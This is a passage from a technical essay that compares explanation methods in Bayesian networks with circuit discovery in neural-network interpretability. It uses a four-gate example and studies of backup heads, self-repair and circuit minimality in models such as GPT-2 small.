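With a tolerance δ of 1% or more, "A is defective" is again the preferred explanation. But Shimony offers no general rule for choosing δ, and suggests that each variable may need a different value, perhaps based on the sampling error in the data.

What an explanation can leave out depends as much on how the tolerance is defined as on its value. Lacave and Díez describe the tolerance as a limit on the difference between P(e | w, x) and P(e | w). Adding "A is sound" to B and C changes the probability of current by 0.0003, and adding "D is sound" changes it by 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.001 would allow dropping either gate. This version is more lenient than Shimony's because it covers only the state that the explanation would have mentioned, whereas his covers every state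 the gate could be in.

Variables with many values cause a different problem. In Shimony's example, someone finds Jack at the train tracks. Either he meant to go there or kidnappers took him, which is fifty times less likely. If he meant to go, he used one of 99 equally likely methods, such as walking or taking a bus. The variable for the method has a hundredth value, "did not go", so it affects whether Jack is at the tracks and the explanation can't omit it. Each method gets only a ninety-ninth of the probability that he meant to go, so kidnapping is about twice as probable as any single method, and the program selects it as the explanation.

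Listing the hiking trails separately had the same effect on the conclusion about Mr. Smith's health. Shimony's solution lets an explanation give a variable a set of values instead of a single one, here "by some method". The set must correspond to a concept the program already has, and the evidence must be equally probable for every value in it. Without such conditions, the most probable explanation would always be that each variable has some value.

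### Usual values and important ones

De Campos and colleagues, whose work Lacave and Díez review, simplify an explanation after the program has found it. The program can omit a value if it is the usual one (such as the absence of meningitis), if the graph shows that the variable is independent, or if the value is almost irrelevant to the observations. The last two criteria gave better results when it was hard to decide which value was usual.

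Gates are normally sound, so the usual-value criterion removes "A and D are sound" however noisy the connections are. The graph criterion removes nothing, since every gate can affect the output. The usual-value criterion is simple and stable, but it can remove a finding the user needs. After someone has seen current, learning that A is sound raises the probability that C is defective from 0.44 to 0.64. Anyone who wants to know why the program identifies C as probably defective should be told that A is sound, even though gates usually are.

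Mean ablation in neural networks has a similar limitation. A component that produces the same output on every prompt appears to do nothing, because replacing that output with its mean leaves it unchanged. The model may still depend on the output, as Wang and colleagues' noisy results with zero ablation suggest.

A builder can also decide in advance which variables are worth mentioning. In DIAVAL, Díez's expert system for heart disease, the builder gave each variable an importance score, with a disease such as mitral stenosis scoring higher than an intermediate state such as raised pressure in the left atrium. The program displays a diagnosis only if its probability and its importance both exceed a threshold. This works well because the builder knows what each variable means to a cardiologist. Researchers can't score attention heads this way until they find out what the heads do.

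### What an omission costs

INSITE, the program that highlights chains of influence, also calculates a cost for leaving out each finding. If d stands for the possible values of the variable the user is interested in, the cost of omitting a finding f is

cost = Σ P(d | e) × log [P(d | e) / P(d | e without f)], summed over the values d

This cost function is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the program's conclusion with all the evidence and its conclusion without f. According to Lacave and Díez, Suermondt compared several cost functions for INSITE and found this one the most suitable.

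Take the hypothesis that C is defective, with perfect connections, when someone has seen current and found A sound. With natural logarithms, the costs in nats are:

| Omitted | Probability that C is defective | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0 |
| "A is sound" | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| "Current flows" | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.62 |

BANTER enters each finding alone, so it would assign no influence to "A is sound". INSITE removes one finding from the full evidence, so it detects the 0.08. INSITE's comparison is the right one for deciding what to omit, since the user will see the other findings.

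The cost of omitting both findings, however, isn't the sum of their individual costs. Omitting both costs 0.62, the same as omitting the current alone. If A had turned out to be defective, omitting that finding alone would cost 0.19, because the unexplained current would then make a defect in C seem more likely, but omitting both findings would cost nothing. INSITE therefore needs to calculate the cost for groups of findings as well as for single ones, and it can, but the number of possible groups doubles with every additional finding.

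Leaving out a statement with a low score can also mislead the user. A program with a threshold of 0.1 nats would drop "A is sound", which scores 0.08. The user would then see a 0.44 probability that C is faulty, instead of 0.64, and would conclude that C is probably sound.

### Omissions that could change the conclusion

In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout (2022) uses that kind of reversal to test whether variables are relevant. The test applies to unobserved variables, which the program sums over to reach its answer. A conclusion is MAP-independent of a set of these variables if it would remain the most probable hypothesis whatever values they turned out to have. Kwisthout argues that ordinary statistical independence counts too many variables as relevant, because a variable can shift the probabilities a little without being able to change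 the answer.

In the four-gate example, if current flows and gate A works, the most probable conclusion is that C is defective, with a probability of 0.64. The state of D is relevant to this conclusion because C must be defective if D works, whereas the probability that C is defective falls back to 0.15 if D is defective. The state of B is irrelevant because B must be defective for any current to flow.

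As with INSITE's costs, testing variables one at a time isn't enough. In one of Kwisthout's examples, a hypothesis is probably false, and two facts are unknown. Learning only one of them can raise the probability of the hypothesis to at most 0.44, so the conclusion stands, but learning both can raise it to 0.6.

*Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* (Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues, 2023) examines how a program can list the relevant variables. A relevant set stays relevant when variables are added, but combining two irrelevant sets can produce a relevant one. The program therefore has to classify sets of variables rather than single variables. It can list only the minimal relevant sets, those that become irrelevant if they lose any member, because every other relevant set contains one of them.

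Finding the sets takes a lot of computation, because n variables have 2ⁿ subsets and checking each one is about as hard as finding a MAP assignment. Valero-Leal and colleagues save time by testing single variables first, combining only the irrelevant ones, and skipping every set that contains a set they have already found relevant.

These results don't guarantee short explanations. Kwisthout notes that typically only a few variables can change a conclusion on their own. But Valero-Leal and colleagues found that, in a car insurance network with five observed variables, 19 of the other 22 could each have their most probable value changed by the combined effect of the variables immediately around them in the graph.

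### Complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues defined completeness and minimality for circuits by removing parts from them. To test completeness, a researcher removes the same set K of components from the circuit C and from the full model M. The circuit is complete if, for every K inside it,

|score(C without K) − score(M without K)|

is small. If the circuit has missed a component that takes over when others fail, the full model will do noticeably better than the circuit for some K. To test minimality, the researcher takes each component v and looks for some K such that

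|score(C without K and v) − score(C without K)|

is large. This is a lenient requirement, because v can make no difference while everything else is in place and still pass. Even a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, so nobody tries every K.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define four grades of minimality, from weak to strong. Each assumes a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful. They illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. Part 1 outputs x₂, and parts 2 and 3 output x₁. Parts 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts do. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

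| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | Part 1 |

A locally minimal circuit can still be larger than it needs to be. The circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 is locally minimal but three times as large as necessary, because part 1 is enough on its own. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so removing only one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. The paper's example of the weakest grade, the circuit of parts 1 to 5, is also locally minimal.

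Stronger grades of minimality take more faithfulness tests to reach. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, and the number of tests it needs grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,500 edges, that would be about 15 tests. Trying to remove each edge once takes 32,500 tests. Repeating this until no single edge can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may take on the order of a billion tests.

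One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The four gates have this property because an extra defect never blocks current, and their subset-minimal explanations are the three basic ones. MAP-independence has a similar property, because a conclusion that holds for every value of several variables still holds when the program averages over some of them. Neural network circuits are not guaranteed to be monotonic, because an added head may make the right answer less likely. Hadad and colleagues guarantee monotonicity with a much more demanding test of faithfulness, in which the circuit must match the model over a whole continuous range of inputs and replacement values.

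For the strongest grade, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components that every faithful circuit must draw on. The gates have two basic blocking sets, {A, B} and {A, C, D}, because current can't flow if every gate in either set is sound. Any sufficient explanation must therefore include a defect from each set, and the smallest choice is A alone. Finding the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is an NP-complete problem. Good solvers can often do it, but only once the blocking sets have been found. The researchers stopped at blocking sets of three components, which guarantees only a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Some of the circuits from their one-pass search matched that limit, which proves that no smaller ones exist.

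Such proofs were possible because the networks were small image classifiers. On a handwritten-digit network, the ordinary method, which tests circuits on sample inputs, found a circuit in 0.3 seconds, with 12.6 neurons on average. Only 19% of these circuits stayed faithful under every slight change to the inputs. The provable method took about ten minutes and needed 15.8 neurons, and all of its circuits stayed faithful. Current verification software can't produce such proofs for large language models, so published language-model circuits usually have none of these guarantees.

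The strongest grade isn't always the most useful for an explanation. For the gates, it selects A over the pair B and C because A is a single item, although the pair is almost as probable.

### A circuit with no indispensable heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a much larger circuit than the one for IOI. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The prompts in this study list sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after happy remarks, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, about twenty "writer" heads attach each sentence's class to the label that follows it. About ninety "reader" heads then find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose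 the most recent label.

To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head at the prompt's last position with its output on a similar prompt. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Adding their reported changes to the intact model's score gives:

| Heads kept at the last position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
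| 79 in the first circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 in the final circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the first circuit keeps about 60% of the score, but the figures here work out to 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. In both cases the 79 heads do far better than a random set, so they include much of what matters for the score.

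The 189-head circuit scores more than twice as high as the intact model. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer does any harm. But removing those heads raises the score, so on balance they were lowering it, and the circuit leaves them out. If faithfulness means reproducing the model's behaviour, the larger circuit is less faithful than the 79-head one. On symbol labels, it misses the intact score by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the 79-head circuit and 0.69 for no heads at all. The larger circuit contains enough to choose the right label, but it doesn't explain why the model chooses that label with so little confidence.

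Minimality fails more plainly. Removing a single reader from the intact model lowers the score by at most 0.09, and removing the most important head of any kind lowers it by only 0.14. Yet removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads changes it by 0.02. A researcher who tested heads one at a time and ignored effects below 0.1 would discard every reader. Kwisthout found the same problem on a smaller scale, with pairs of unknown facts.

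Gao and Gao explain this by a limit on each head's output. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the score, so a score of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In practice, half of the change between two opposite prompts comes from 14 heads, and 80% comes from 46. They did not run Wang and colleagues' more lenient test, which counts a head if it matters once other heads are removed, and many of the readers might pass it.

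### Whether a short explanation exists

These results leave open whether a short explanation doesn't exist or researchers just haven't found it. One way to investigate is to build a network that ought to have short explanations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons recovers 95% of that probability with all other neurons set to zero. These neurons respond to things like a character's hunger or promote verbs about eating.

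For 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached the same standard with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These circuits are very small for a model with about 41,000 neurons, but the sparse model needs MLPs eight times as wide as those of an ordinary model of the same depth to predict text equally well. The count also covers only MLP neurons, so it leaves out whatever the attention heads do to combine "Jack" and "hungry".

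In ordinary models, how much an explanation can leave out depends on how closely it has to match the model's output. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, early 2026) concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, though it varies with the input. A few months later, the same group's *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* reported widespread sparsity in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The group ranked edges by the size of the numbers each one carries, built subgraphs of increasing size, and compared each subgraph's predictions with the full model's on sentences from Wikipedia.

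| Share of edges kept | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|
| About 0.1% | The most probable next token |
| About 1% | The top 40–60% of the probability |
| Roughly ten times more | Finer detail in the rest of the distribution |

This table helps reconcile the two conclusions, since it takes few edges to reproduce a model's top prediction but many to reproduce the whole distribution. The figures are upper limits on subgraph size, because a better way of choosing edges might find smaller subgraphs. Ranking edges by size also doesn't guarantee that the chosen ones cause the output.

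An explanation that keeps only 0.1% of a model's edges can still be long. Kervadec and colleagues count edges separately for each token, so a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges on a 100-token prompt, and the smallest subgraph that recovers the top token would contain about 5,000 of them. Two unrelated prompts share about half of the components in such subgraphs, so many of the shared components probably do general work that explains little about either prompt. Rare words and uncertain predictions need more edges, so a circuit found on easy, predictable examples is likely to make the model look simpler than it usually is.

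A long circuit can have a short description if its parts fall into groups. Gao and Gao summarise about ninety heads as "readers", much as Shimony's program summarises 99 ways of travelling as "some method". Shimony allowed this only when it made no difference which member of the group was involved, and the readers don't quite meet that condition. When Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers they were testing, the score on rare-word labels fell by 0.89. Making the remaining three four times as strong recovered only about half the loss. "Readers" fairly describes what these heads have in common, but each also contributes something the name doesn't cover.

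### Reporting an omission

Since nobody can avoid choosing a threshold, an explanation should report the effect of what it leaves out. The most useful figure is the effect of removing all the omitted parts together. When Gao and Gao removed all the heads outside their 79-head circuit at once, the score on symbol labels fell by 0.28. They also removed these heads one band of layers at a time, which lowered the score by 0.16 for the early layers and 0.07 for the middle ones, and raised it by 0.09 for the late ones. These changes add up to a net loss of 0.14, so a reader who saw only the separate effects would underestimate the combined effect by half.

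Using a single threshold also hides how much the result depends on that threshold. Scores for circuits of several sizes, like those Kervadec and colleagues report, show whether doubling the circuit would have added much.

Readers also need to know whether the omitted parts could change the answer. Valero-Leal and colleagues connect relevant sets with arguments that have exceptions, which suggests wording such as "C is probably defective, unless D turns out to be defective". The same-decision probability measures how likely the conclusion is to survive testing D. Given current and a sound A, D is sound with a probability of 0.57, so testing D has a 43% chance of overturning the conclusion. A circuit study can similarly report how many prompts change the model's top answer when only the circuit is left running.

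Finally, a report should list what kept running outside the circuit. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the last position, so the whole model still processed the example sentences. For Jack's prompt, a full statement would be that 11 neurons recover 95% of the probability of "eat" with every attention head still running, and that removing those neurons leaves 20% of that probability.

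## Parts that overlap, combine or cancel

In Gao and Gao's circuit for in-context learning, removing any one reader head made little difference, but removing twenty together did serious damage. Testing parts one at a time is misleading whenever the effect of one part depends on the others. Bayesian network researchers ran into the same problem, because evidence for one cause of an observation changes how likely the other causes are.

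### Explaining away

The prior probability that gate A is defective is 0.016. Seeing current at the output raises the probability to 0.409. Suppose a technician then finds that B and C are both defective. With perfect connections, those two defects guarantee the current, so the current is no longer evidence about A. The probability that A is defective falls back to 0.016, an effect researchers call explaining away.

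If the technician finds only that B is defective, A's probability falls part of the way, to 0.065. The probability that C is defective rises from 0.439 to 0.607, because B lets current through only with the help of C or D. So confirming one cause can also make another more likely. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give a test for which of the two will happen. For two independent causes a and b of an observed effect e, it compares

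P(e | both) × P(e | neither) with P(e | only a) × P(e | only b)

The causes explain each other away if the left side is smaller and support each other if it is larger. For A and B, the left side is 0 because no current flows when both are sound. For B and C, the left side is 1 × 0.016 and the right side is 0.114 × 0.016, so they support each other.

An unobserved third cause x can reverse the answer. In Druzdzel and Henrion's example, the effect has these probabilities:

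| Causes present | x present | x absent | x unknown, 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Only one of them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both × neither | 0.594 | 0 | 0.297 |
| One × one | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Someone who knows that x is present, or knows that it is absent, should treat a and b as competitors, while someone who doesn't know should treat them as allies. This reversal can't happen in a noisy-OR network, where each cause can produce the effect independently of the others, as Harry's cold and allergy do. Lacave and Díez describe explaining away as typical of such networks. In other networks, and perhaps in neural networks too, averaging over a third factor may misrepresent how two parts are related in every individual case.

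### What a part adds to an explanation

Yuan and colleagues measure what a new claim y contributes to an explanation x that someone already holds. Their conditional Bayes factor is

CBF(y; e | x) = P(e | y, x) / P(e | not y, x)

In their network, with its slightly unreliable connections, "A is defective" scores 39.44 alone and only 1.03 once the explanation includes the defects in B and C. With perfect connections, the factors for A and C are:

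| Explanation already held | Factor for "A is defective" | Factor for "C is defective" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 4.4 |
| B is defective | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| B and C are defective | 1 | – |
| A is defective | – | 1 |

No single number describes how important C is. Its defect matters somewhat alone, twice as much alongside B's, and not at all alongside A's.

Yuan and colleagues also show that adding y to an explanation x raises the generalized Bayes factor only if y's conditional factor exceeds P(not x) / P(not x | e). When x is "B is defective", this threshold is 0.9 / 0.368 = 2.4. C's factor exceeds it, so C belongs in the explanation. When x is "B and C are defective", the threshold is 0.985 / 0.617 = 1.6, and A's factor is too low for A to be added. The probabilities determine this threshold, whereas someone has to choose Shimony's tolerance. But a search that adds variables one at a time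 can still miss the best explanation, for the same reason that explanation trees can.

### When influences conflict

Parts can also work against each other. A qualitative network records only whether each influence is positive or negative, so opposite signs combine to "?". Renooij and van der Gaag (1999) give an example in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*. Antibiotics make typhoid less likely, and typhoid causes diarrhoea, but antibiotics also cause diarrhoea by disturbing the gut bacteria. A program that multiplies signs along each path gets a minus through typhoid and a plus through the bacteria, so it can't determine whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely.

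They fix this by dividing influences into strong and weak, using a cut-off on the change in probability. With a cut-off of 0.30, both steps through typhoid are strong and both steps through the bacteria are weak. The typhoid path therefore lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, while the bacterial path raises it by at most 0.09. The program can now infer that antibiotics either lower the probability of diarrhoea or leave it unchanged.

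The program must track path length to make such comparisons. Two strong steps in a row guarantee a change of only 0.09, while one weak step could produce up to 0.30, so the program still returns "?" when a strong two-step path opposes a weak one-step path. Renooij and van der Gaag doubt that any purely qualitative method could resolve every conflict.

A "?" can also spread to any variable that depends on it, even if the conflict lies in one small part of the network. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs*, by Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues (2000), deals with this by finding the pivot, which is the node closest to the observation among those whose sign would settle the answer. The program then reports what the pivot's sign depends on. In the antibiotics example, it could report that diarrhoea becomes less likely if the effect through typhoid is stronger than the effect through the bacteria.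 This is more useful than a "?" because the user learns what to find out.

Circuit researchers can measure the size of an effect, so they never have to report "?". But a measured effect near zero can be just as uninformative, because the component may do nothing, or it may help by one route and harm by another. Reporting the effect of each route separately would distinguish these cases.

### Findings that belong together

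Factor arguments join findings that must be considered together, as with the two fair coins. For larger combinations of paths, Sevilla and colleagues' program tries every way of dividing the combination and keeps it whole only if every division gives a noticeably different answer. The defects in B and C would therefore count as one argument for the current, since neither guarantees it alone.

This rule is good at detecting parts that depend on each other, but worse at detecting duplicates. Suppose the user also learns that A is defective. A's defect makes the current certain, and so do B's and C's together. Multiplying the two certainties gives a certainty, and all three defects together also make the current certain, so the definition treats the two arguments as independent. The user would get two separate arguments without being told that either makes the other superfluous, which the conditional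 Bayes factor of 1 does show.

Checking every combination also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. In their experiments, Sevilla and colleagues combined at most two paths, which would miss cases where three findings matter only together.

### The gates as a computation

So far the gates have been unknown facts to infer from the current, but they can also serve as a small computation whose parts are all known. A gate is active if it lets current through. Suppose A, B and C are active and D is not. To find out which gates matter, a researcher could remove them one at a time from the working circuit, or start with every gate inactive and restore them one at a time.

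| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one gate from the working circuit | Current still flows | Current still flows | Current still flows |
| Restore one gate to an inactive circuit | Current returns | No current | No current |
| Remove A, then one more gate | – | Current stops | Current stops |

Removing one gate at a time suggests that no gate matters, because A is enough without B and C, and B and C together are enough without A. Restoring one gate at a time identifies A but misses B and C, because neither works without the other. A researcher who combined the results of both tests would still miss the route through B and C. Removing B or C has a visible effect only if A has already been removed.

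A search that removes parts one at a time, without restoring them, would find a working route, but which one it finds depends on the order. If it tries removing A first, it ends with B and C, and if it tries removing B first, it ends with A alone.

GPT-2 small has the same weakness on a larger scale. It needs the MLPs after the first layer as a group to do the IOI task, but Wang and colleagues found that it could still do the task with any one of them removed.

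### AND, OR and ADDER relations

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between removal and restoration to classify how a component's inputs combine. They remove a connection by resample ablation, taking the replacement value from an altered prompt, such as an IOI sentence with one name changed. To restore a connection, they run the altered prompt and put the normal value back. They distinguish three relations, shown here for a component with two inputs:

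| Relation | Remove one input | Restore one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | Effect lost | Nothing changes |
| OR: needs either | Nothing changes | Effect returns |
| ADDER: sums them | Effect shrinks | Effect partly returns |

A simple threshold in a neural network can behave like a logic gate. In one toy transformer, two heads each output 1, and the next step receives their sum, x. The function ReLU(x − 1), which replaces negative values with 0, gives 1 only if both heads are present. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 if at least one head is present.

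Chen and colleagues classify connections in a real model by searching for two circuits of the same size, one by removal and one by restoration. They label connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The sizes have to match because a removal circuit that is too large picks up extra ADDER connections, which are then mislabeled as AND.

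They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For connections labelled AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For those labelled ADDER, removing two did much more damage than removing one. For those labelled OR, removing one did little damage, but this only weakly confirms the label because the removal search had already left those connections out.

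They then compared circuits from the combined method with ordinary removal circuits on IOI and two other tasks, using three search algorithms and sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting the combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than deleting a removal circuit of the same size, which suggests that removal had left working alternatives behind. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by these amounts:

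| Search algorithm | Reduction in edges that differ |
|---|---|
| ACDC, which removes edges one after another | 21.8 |
| EAP, which estimates effects from gradients | 4.7 |
| EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep | 89.6 |

Chen and colleagues report only the reductions in disagreement, so it isn't clear what share of the disagreement remains. They also acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than the removal circuits overall. The theory predicts this, since a circuit needs only one input of each OR to reproduce the model's output. A researcher who judges circuits only by faithfulness therefore has no reason to look for the other inputs.

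The labels make sense for the known IOI heads. AND connections mostly bring together heads with different jobs. For example, the induction heads need input from both the Duplicate Token Heads and heads that copy information about the previous token. OR connections mostly come from heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. We can learn less about the model from the proportions of the three relations, because they depend on the circuit-discovery algorithm. ACDC finds roughly equal numbers of each, while EdgePruning finds mostly ADDER connections.

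The theory assumes that the component receiving the inputs connects directly to the output. The four gates break this assumption because the AND of B and C feeds into an OR with A, which is why both single-gate tests miss them. Induction heads and S-Inhibition Heads also act through later heads, so their labels are less secure than the theory suggests. The IOI circuit also contains parts that oppose other parts, and none of the three relations describes this.

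### Backup heads and negative heads

The IOI circuit's backup heads copy the right name only when researchers disable the three regular Name Mover Heads. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of the damage from an ablation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hides. On its prompts, the model scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one, and removing all three Name Movers reduced that gap by only 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

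They prove that a backup that is completely dormant can look identical to an irrelevant head in any test of single heads on the intact model. Their solution is to test every other head twice:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the Name Movers are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

This works like the third row of the gate table. It also resembles the conditional Bayes factor in measuring a part's contribution relative to other parts. The conditional factor drops when a rival explanation is already present, and growth is high when a head matters more without its rivals.

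Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 77% for the best score taken only after removal. The result depended on which heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure for growth dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

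The success is less surprising than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups in a similar way, by removing the Name Movers and looking for heads that responded. A further experiment by Gong and colleagues is more convincing. They removed the Name Movers and held the backup heads they had found at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell sharply. Researchers must still know the primary heads before they can use the method to look for backups.

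Wang and colleagues also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Removing either one makes GPT-2 more confident in the right answer. The researchers speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. A search that keeps only the parts whose removal lowers the score would discard both heads.

### A switch or a counterweight

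Negative heads could also explain self-repair. If a head always lowers the score of the Name Movers' answer, removing the Name Movers leaves it with less to counteract. It then lowers the score by less, so the score recovers a little, and an observer may conclude that a backup has switched on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the judgement. They set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the judgement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

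contribution = own + γ × λ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive slope passes the signal on. Of 81 units downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The units were selected for writing words about truth or falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which suggests that the contributions changed steadily with the dose rather than staying flat and then jumping like a switch.

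In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The same head can be both a counterweight and a dormant backup as Gong and colleagues describe it, though the two descriptions seem to conflict. Suppose a head has own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup in a test with only those two conditions. But it contributes 0.5 at half the dose, which shows that it responds before the signal is completely gone.

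Counterweights probably don't explain all self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads, one at a time, from another small model, Pythia-410M. These heads retrieve information from the prompt. As the counterweight account predicts, heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, but the response of a separate group of backup heads also grew. The backup heads did not respond the same way when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, so their response depends on some less direct route.

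### Belief and damage

Explaining away and self-repair both involve one part making up for another, but only self-repair changes the parts themselves. Learning that B and C are defective changes what a technician should believe about A, but not A itself. Likewise, learning that A is sound may make a defect in C more probable, but it doesn't change whether C is defective. In self-repair, removing the Name Movers changes what other heads do, and researchers can observe this change directly in those heads' outputs.

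The two cases also differ in how often parts overlap. Defects are rare, so rival causes seldom occur together. Given current, the probability that A, B and C are all defective is 0.6%, so single-gate removal rarely fails for this reason. In a transformer, every head runs on every prompt, so overlap may be normal.

This affects what an explanation can safely omit. A conditional Bayes factor of 1 is a good reason to leave A out of a diagnosis that already includes B and C. A backup head may add as little to an account of how GPT-2 normally picks a name, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from picking the right name needs to know about it, because deleting the three Name Movers would reduce that name's lead by only about 11%.

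## Handling several explanations that fit equally well

For the four gates, A alone and B with C have nearly equal scores, and people's choices split almost evenly between them. If a program prints only the top explanation, the user can't see that the other scored almost as high. Yuan and colleagues give two further reasons for printing several explanations. A large gap between the top two scores should make the user more confident in the top explanation, and the list helps the user see how sensitive the ranking is to small changes in the model's probabilities.

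### Lists of near-copies

The obvious method is to keep the k highest-scoring explanations instead of just one. For the gates with slightly unreliable connections, the generalized Bayes factor (GBF) gives this list:

| Explanation | GBF | Kept after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| B and C defective | 42.62 | Yes |
| B and C defective, A sound | 42.15 | No |
| B and C defective, D sound | 39.93 | No |
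| B and C defective, A and D sound | 39.56 | No |
| A defective | 39.44 | Yes |
| A defective, B sound | 36.98 | No |
| A defective, C sound | 35.99 | No |
| B and D defective | 35.88 | Yes |

The first four explanations are effectively the same, because three of them only add that an idle gate is sound. A user who asked for three explanations would get B with C three times, and would have to ask for eight to see B with D.

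Yuan and colleagues narrow the list with two rules. The first, strong dominance, removes an explanation if a shorter one contained in it scores at least as high. This filters out explanations with padding such as "A is sound". The second, weak dominance, removes an explanation if a longer one that contains it scores higher. This filters out fragments such as "B is defective", because adding C raises the score. The three highest-scoring explanations that remain are the three basic ones.

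In an earlier paper, Yuan and colleagues tested these filtered lists on simulated faults in five diagnostic networks. They measured how many of the faults in an explanation were real and how many of the real faults it included. Going from one explanation to three improved the results for the filtered lists but not for lists of the most probable complete assignments. They suspect that the complete assignments mostly agreed about the faults and differed only in unimportant details. However, they scored each list by its most precise explanation, which a real user couldn't identify, so the test shows that the filtered lists were more likely to contain a good explanation, but not that users would pick it.

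The filter's result also depends on the score. Suppose Mr. Smith dies on his holiday, and the network lists a hundred hiking trails separately. Being unhealthy gives him a 0.26 probability of dying, and also hiking on any particular trail raises it to 0.9. Ranking by likelihood therefore produces a hundred tied explanations, one for each trail. With GBF, each of the hundred scores about 15, while "unhealthy" alone scores 26 and dominates them all. This shortens the list but loses the useful information that he went hiking. Shimony's sets of values would keep both facts, that he was unhealthy and that he hiked on some trail.

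Near-copies can also crowd out better explanations during the search. A beam search keeps a fixed number of promising explanations and extends them one variable at a time, so the extensions of a single good candidate may soon fill all the places. *Hierarchical Beam Search for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Zhu and Yuan, 2015) limits how many extensions of each candidate the search can keep. On a car insurance network, a search that kept 160 candidates found the best known explanation in 879 of 1,000 cases without a limit and in 897 with a limit of two. With a limit of one, it found the best known explanation in only 801 cases because it had to discard good candidates.

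### Two circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues put similar pressure on a search for circuits, but they wanted to find rivals to the first circuit. Their method gives every edge in GPT-2 small an adjustable probability of being kept, and trains these probabilities to minimise

loss = task error + λ₁ × size + λ₂ × incompleteness + λ₃ × overlap

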